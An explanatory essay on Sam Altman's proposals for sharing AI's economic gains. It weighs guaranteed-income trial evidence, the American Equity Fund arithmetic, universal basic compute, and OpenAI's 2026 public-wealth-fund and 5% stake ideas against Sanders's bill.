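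*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that recipients worked somewhat less. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours per week, compared with an average of 30. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Not counting the payments, recipients' own yearly income was about $1,800 lower, and household income fell by 28 cents for every dollar received. On Altman's question about economic value, the study therefore suggests that recipients' households earned less while the payments lasted.

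Recipients spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure. The extra security did not lead to better jobs, and the researchers ruled out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Still, most recipients who had jobs kept them, and the reduction in work cost the government only about 4 cents in lost tax for each dollar paid out.

The results gave little support to Altman's hope for startups. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on entrepreneurship reports that by the third year, 63% of recipients and 57% of the comparison group had an idea for a business. But recipients were not significantly more likely to start one, and the data make an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points unlikely. The businesses were small. One participant printed T-shirts, and another bought a vending machine for an apartment block.

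OpenResearch did report more business activity among Black recipients. By the third year, 43% of them had started or helped start a business, compared with 34% of Black participants in the comparison group. Among women, the figures were 36% and 31%. These results are less certain than the overall one because the researchers had planned to compare entrepreneurship by age and education, not by race or sex. Recipients from better-off households were more likely to buy materials for a business, so $1,000 a month may help people start one mainly when they have other money too.

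The study found no significant increase in college education. Recipients in their twenties seemed to get slightly more and older recipients slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that other members of recipients' households were more likely to study or train.

Altman wrote in 2014 that if some people create 10,000 times as much value as others, a basic income could be worthwhile even if only a few recipients did something productive. The OpenResearch study can't test this. If the payments led one recipient in 100,000 to found a great company, a trial with 1,000 recipients would almost certainly not include such a founder.

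Other American trials have had better results for employment. A guaranteed income raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomized pilots, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper. But many of the pilots were small, and several of the best-known ones paid much less than OpenResearch did or ended sooner.

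Studies without a comparison group can mislead. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment reports that employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients during the program, but also from 59% to 74% in the comparison group, because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, reports in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programs it counted. Its review combines randomized trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

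### Three years for a thousand people

The OpenResearch payments lasted three years, and Vivalt and colleagues believe recipients were well aware that they would end. Someone who gives up a job during the payments has to find another one afterwards, so a permanent income might lead more people to stop working. It might also encourage them to take a long degree or start a business that needs years to make money. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

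A universal payment could also change wages and prices, but 1,000 recipients spread over 19 counties are too few to have that effect. If every cleaner in Chicago had a basic income, employers might have to pay more to keep them, or cleaners might be able to accept less. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Basic Income and Labor Supply* that, in theory, a basic income could raise or lower employment and could shift the gains from a job toward either workers or employers. Landlords might also raise rents. Altman expected prices to rise, but his 2016 call for research did not include the cost of living in the study.

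Recipients in the trial also did not have to pay for it, because donors did. A national program would need higher taxes or cuts to other benefits. The organizers worked to protect participants' existing benefits, and helped get a law passed in Illinois for this purpose. They excluded people on disability benefits, who might have lost those benefits by receiving the payments. The trial is therefore closer to Gale's supplement than to Altman's replacement, and it provides little evidence about the old and sick people who would lose most from a replacement.

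Finally, jobs were plentiful for much of the trial, whereas Altman proposed a basic income for a future in which billions of people can't find work. In that future, it would hardly matter if a payment made people less eager to look for jobs, and how they live without jobs would matter more.

### Inequality and contribution

Altman conceded that a basic income might do little about the feeling of inequality, because giving everyone the same $15,000 leaves the income gap between any two people unchanged, apart from the taxes that pay for it. The OpenResearch study did not test this directly, but recipients' life satisfaction rose in the first year and returned to the comparison group's level by the second. Concern about the feeling of inequality may help explain why Altman later turned from cash to ownership.

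The trial gives mixed support to Altman's belief that most people want to be productive. Recipients used some of the money to work less, although the jobs open to them were often poor. Miller reports some evidence in *New Research* that they also came to see work as more important.

At the GovAI seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind raised a related difficulty, which he calls the "contribution problem". He said that people feel solidarity partly because they believe everyone contributes through work and taxes. A basic income shares out money, but it does not give people a way to contribute or to be seen contributing. If some people live on the payment without working, those who pay for it may resent them.

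Gale replied that studies show only a small reduction in work, and that making sure people have food and shelter matters much more. If people were still concerned, he said, the government could add a subsidy for low wages, or a guaranteed job, which he thought "a little more Orwellian". His reply works well while jobs exist, but does less to answer Susskind's worry about a society in which many people have nothing to contribute that others need.

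Altman agreed with Susskind and called a basic income "only half the solution". He hoped that AI would help people make art, games and useful things for their communities, and that many people would help train AI and decide what values it should have. Art and games might give people a purpose, but taxpayers may not see a neighbor's hobby as a contribution. Training AI could count as a contribution, but only while AI needs people to train it.

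In 2014 Altman had mentioned a more direct answer, requiring recipients to work ten hours a week for the government. At $15,000 a year, this would pay almost $29 an hour, and everyone could see that recipients were contributing. But if all 245 million adults took part, the government would have to find work equal to about 61 million full-time jobs, when the federal government employed fewer than 3 million civilians. It would be hard to find that much useful work if computers had already taken most ordinary jobs.

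## From cash payments to shared ownership

A basic income gives people money to spend but does not change who owns companies, machines and land. Since 2017 Altman has looked for ways to give everyone a share of those assets, or of what they produce. His proposals differ considerably in what people would receive and who would pay for it.

### A share of GDP

In "American Equity", Altman proposed giving every adult US citizen a yearly share of GDP. He compared the idea to a joint-stock company, whose shareholders all gain when it does well, and to the Homestead Acts, under which the government gave public land to settlers. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars a year and rise to 10 to 20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled.

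GDP per person was about $60,000 in 2017. At twice that level, 10% of GDP would give each adult about $15,500 a year, and 20% would give about $31,000. Federal taxes brought in about 17% of GDP in 2017, so paying out 20% would have taken more than the government's entire revenue. Altman suggested in a footnote that the country could tax capital and labor at the same rates and eventually replace some aid programs, but he didn't estimate how much money this would provide.

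Despite its name, American Equity is closer to a basic income than to a share in a company. People would receive money from the government, and Altman left open whether they could sell their future payments or borrow against them. The main difference from his $15,000 basic income is that the payment would grow with the economy without Congress having to raise it.

### The American Equity Fund

Four years later, in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed giving citizens real shares through an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to all citizens over 18.

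He estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. US companies were worth about $50 trillion in 2021 and private land about $30 trillion, and he assumed that both would double in ten years. He then took off 15% because the taxes would make these assets less attractive to own, and divided the revenue among 250 million adults:

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million ≈ $13,600

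About $8,500 of this would come as shares and $5,100 as cash.

The sum doesn't depend on an AI boom. It assumes that asset values double in ten years, which means growth of about 7% a year. Altman says this is no more than American companies have averaged over the past century, although he expects land to rise somewhat faster than it has before. Each adult would get about $27,200 if asset values quadrupled instead, and $6,800 if they didn't grow. Altman counts the value of all US companies, although smaller ones would be exempt.

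His 15% figure is harder to defend. Suppose a piece of land earns $5,000 a year in rent and sells for $100,000, a return of 5%. Buyers who still want 5% after the tax will pay only about $66,700, because the tax will take about $1,700 of the rent each year. If companies and land both lost a third of their value, the yearly payment would be about $10,700.

The timing is also a problem. To make the plan easier to pass, Altman would phase the taxes in and reach the full 2.5% only after GDP had grown by 50%. He says the last 50% increase took 13 years. At ordinary growth rates, people would still not be getting the full payment after ten years.

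### Who would pay

Altman thought it would be easiest for companies to pay by issuing new shares. Suppose a company with 975 million shares issues another 25 million to the fund, which then owns 2.5% of the company. The company spends no cash, but an investor who owned 10% of it now owns 9.75%. If the company issues shares at the same rate every year, the investor owns about 7.8% after ten years, and the original owners together hold only half of the company after about 27 years.

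The owners could still get richer. If the company doubled in value over the first ten years, the investor's stake would be worth about 55% more instead of 100%. This is why Altman wanted the tax on companies to be much smaller than their average growth rate.

Savers with pension funds would pay too, but most would get back more than they lost. On Altman's figures, an adult would need more than about $340,000 in taxed shares to lose more through dilution than the $8,500 they received in new shares, and land worth more than about $204,000 to owe more in land tax than the $5,100 they received in cash. Few Americans own that much of either. People with valuable land and little income could still have trouble paying the land tax.

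Altman foresaw several ways companies might avoid the tax. They might move abroad, so he would tax them according to how much of their revenue came from America. They might stay private, so he would let large private companies build up a tax debt for a limited time and then settle it in shares or cash. He was more worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. A company worth $100 billion that pays out $10 billion is worth about $90 billion afterwards, so it owes less tax.

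At the GovAI seminar in 2022, William Gale said that he loved the idea of making everybody an owner, but that the difficulty with wealth taxes was administering them. If the government taxed companies and land, he said, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that he had chosen to tax companies partly because their share prices make their value easy to measure. He was willing to leave yachts and art untaxed because they don't compound and so can't create a runaway fortune.

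That works better for yachts than for companies with no share price, which an assessor would have to value every year. Land is also hard to value, because most of it is sold with the buildings on it. Altman suggested using federal assessors, or local ones whose estimates the government would check against actual sales. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Altman told the seminar that his policy ideas were "probably bad" and that it should take his predictions about technology more seriously.

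### Prices that halve every two years

The title of the 2021 essay refers to the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. After ten years, these things would cost 1/32 as much, so $13,500 would buy what $432,000 buys today.

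He expected this because labor makes up much of the cost of most goods. If robots built by other robots can mine the materials and put up a house, the house costs little more than renting the robots. But his example assumes that the buyer already owns the land, and robots can't make more land.

Gale answered with the economist William Baumol's "cost disease." A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. But barbers could take jobs in industries where productivity and pay have risen, so barbershops have to pay them more, and haircuts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Gale similarly expected health care and education, which depend on human contact, to improve more slowly than computing.

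He said he would count it as a massive change if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy. If prices in that half fell to match and prices in the other half stayed the same, a basket of goods that costs $100 today would cost about $59 after ten years, compared with about $3 on Altman's path. The basket could never cost less than $50, however fast the first half improved.

Baumol's mechanism depends on workers having better-paid jobs to go to. In the future Altman describes, where the price of many kinds of labor falls toward zero, haircuts might become cheap, but only because barbers would earn very little. Cheaper goods would help people who still had another income, which makes the payments from the fund more important.

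So far AI has become much cheaper, but prices overall have not fallen. In "Three Observations", a February 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that the cost of using AI of a given quality was falling about tenfold every year. American consumer prices have still risen by more than a fifth since March 2021. In the same post, Altman predicted that land and luxury goods might become dramatically more expensive.

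Falling prices do little to reduce the feeling of inequality that Altman stressed in 2014. If everything costs 1/32 as much, a person with $1,000 and a person with $1 million can both buy 32 times as much, and the millionaire is still a thousand times richer. By 2021 Altman had largely accepted this. He called some inequality critical and offered "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one".

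### Shares or cash

Altman hoped that ownership would change how people felt about inequality, even if the inequality remained. He gave the seminar the example of someone who receives either $3,000 or one share of Amazon, just before the share price rises by 25%. A person given the cash resents Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, for getting richer, while a person given the share is pleased to have gained too. Altman had seen something similar in Silicon Valley, where employees with stock seemed more committed to their companies than employees with high salaries.

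The person with one share would have gained $750, while Bezos, who owned roughly 50 million shares at the time, would have gained about $37 billion, widening the gap between them. Altman offered no data on whether the $750 would make up for the wider gap.

An experiment in Israel suggests that even small holdings can change people's politics. Before the 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters small amounts of stock, or money to invest in it. These voters became somewhat more likely to support parties that favored a peace settlement, apparently because they had begun to think about what conflict costs the economy. Under Altman's plan, the same effect might lead voters who own shares in AI companies to oppose safety rules that would lower the share price. Altman acknowledged that the government would have to balance the desire for higher share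 prices against things like human rights and the environment.

Gale thought that the choice between shares and cash would matter little at first. Over ten or twenty years it could matter more, because people are more likely to keep shares than to save cash. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against their future payments, but he doesn't propose to stop them from selling shares they have already received. Someone behind on the rent would probably sell. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many people quickly sold theirs for very little. If most Americans sold their shares each year, the American Equity Fund would in effect pay a basic income, and wealthier investors would buy the shares back.

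### Control over capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank plans like these by how much control they give citizens over the assets that produce the income. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. Charity from the robots' owners ranks lowest, because it gives everyone else no control. A basic income ranks next, since citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens a little more control, because the state can also act as a shareholder and keeps its dividends if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, people own shares directly and can vote them without going through the state.

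As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine that each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a switch to shut it down. They acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but they include it because workers today can strike, and people would lose that power if machines did all the work.

The case for more control rests on a theory about why democracies support poor people. Industrial economies needed educated workers living in cities, and those workers could organize and strike. If the economy stops needing them, the people who control it may eventually stop paying for a basic income. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labor has little economic value, especially the old. But old people have families who work and vote, and most old people once worked themselves, so their pensions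 may not show how a country would treat a whole population without work.

Even if control matters, the government could pay people cash and let them buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons that might not be enough: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may threaten everyone else, and a large fund can invest and vote more effectively than millions of small shareholders.

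On this scale, American Equity is a form of basic income, while the American Equity Fund comes close to universal basic capital because shares would go into people's own accounts. Altman doesn't say whether those shares would carry voting rights. Without them, people would share in a company's profits but have no say in how it used its machines.

### A share of computing power

In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman suggested universal basic compute. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity that runs a future AI model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research. He returned to the idea in "Three Observations", where he worried that the balance of power between capital and labor could "easily get messed up". He considered giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", but thought that making AI as cheap as possible might be enough.

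The value of such a slice depends on how the government or company defines it. If AI becomes ten times cheaper each year, the right to a fixed amount of AI work loses 90% of its value annually. A fixed percentage of all computing capacity would hold its value better, but someone would have to take that capacity from the companies that built it. People who needed food or housing would have to sell their slice, so they would depend on its market price.

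In 2025 Altman began to speak of "universal extreme wealth" instead of a basic income. He wanted people to have an ownership share in what AI creates, because he thought a payment alone would leave them without a sense of agency. He did not say who would provide the wealth.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a collection of ideas for governments preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to The Decoder, the ideas include shared ownership through a public wealth fund that would pay its returns to citizens, taxes on what companies earn from AI, a higher capital gains tax for people with the largest incomes, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI also raised the possibility of taxing firms that replace workers with machines. Gale had told the 2022 seminar that a robot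 tax was "a really bad idea", because nobody could say why a washing machine or an operating system didn't count as a robot.

Semafor reports that Altman had already taken the idea of a fund to the White House in 2025, when he offered to give the Trump administration some of OpenAI's equity. He had in mind a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

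In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. His bill would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he couldn't support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general idea, Fortune (2026) reports. That same week President Trump said that a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios's *Trump* (2026).

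The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The deal would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether other AI companies supported it, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Neither side appears to have announced an agreement since.

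### What 5% would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion, or $250 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's figures. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5% of its value each year would give each adult $12.50 a year.

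Sanders estimates that his fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year at first (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). If the same companies gave 5% instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100.

| | Who would pay | What people would get |
|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | Owners of large companies and land, every year | About $13,500 a year per adult after ten years, in shares and cash |
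| 5% of OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI's shareholders, once | About $12.50 a year per adult, from a stake worth $250 each |
| Sanders's fund (2026) | Shareholders of the largest AI companies, once | About $1,000 a year per person |

The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken 5% of OpenAI in about two years and continued to take more after that. A public fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need about $67.5 trillion to give every adult $13,500 a year, which is 54 times OpenAI's entire value. Alaska can pay noticeable dividends because its fund holds more than $100,000 per resident, spread over many investments.

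The proposals also differ in how much power they would give the public. Sanders's fund would own half of each company, and an independent commission could block decisions that hurt Americans. Other shareholders could usually outvote a fund with 5%. Either fund would rank below the 2021 plan on Trammell and Ho's scale, because the state would hold the shares on citizens' behalf. Altman might avoid this by putting shares directly into Trump Accounts, but OpenAI's shares would be hard to sell while the company remained private. Altman had said it would not go public in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*.

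### Whose interests the plan serves

A writer at Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's April paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy presented as policy. The paper proposes helping workers start companies by using AI to handle their overheads, but specifies no role for state or federal government. The writer called this proposal a product pitch. The paper also sets no tax rates and no size for the fund, so readers can't calculate what a citizen would get or what OpenAI would pay. Altman's 2021 essay gave enough detail to calculate both.

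The 5% stake could serve OpenAI's interests more directly. As The Decoder notes, a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to rescue the company if its investments went badly. It would also have a reason to let OpenAI release its models. News of the offer came days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. Altman had been making the offer since 2025, so the delay can't have been his original motive, but the government would have a conflict of interest whatever his motives were.

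OpenAI describes the ideas in its paper as "intentionally early and exploratory" and as a starting point for others to refine or challenge. By June the company had received more than 400 responses, and it was offering people who would develop the ideas further grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Presenting the ideas as exploratory is a fair answer to the complaint about missing rates, at least for a first draft, but it doesn't address the complaint about self-interest. OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times on the stake. A compulsory tax like the one Altman proposed in 2021 would leave less room for a bargain, because OpenAI would owe the shares regardless of how the government treated its models. The government would still become a shareholder if it kept the shares, which is a reason to pass them on to citizens.
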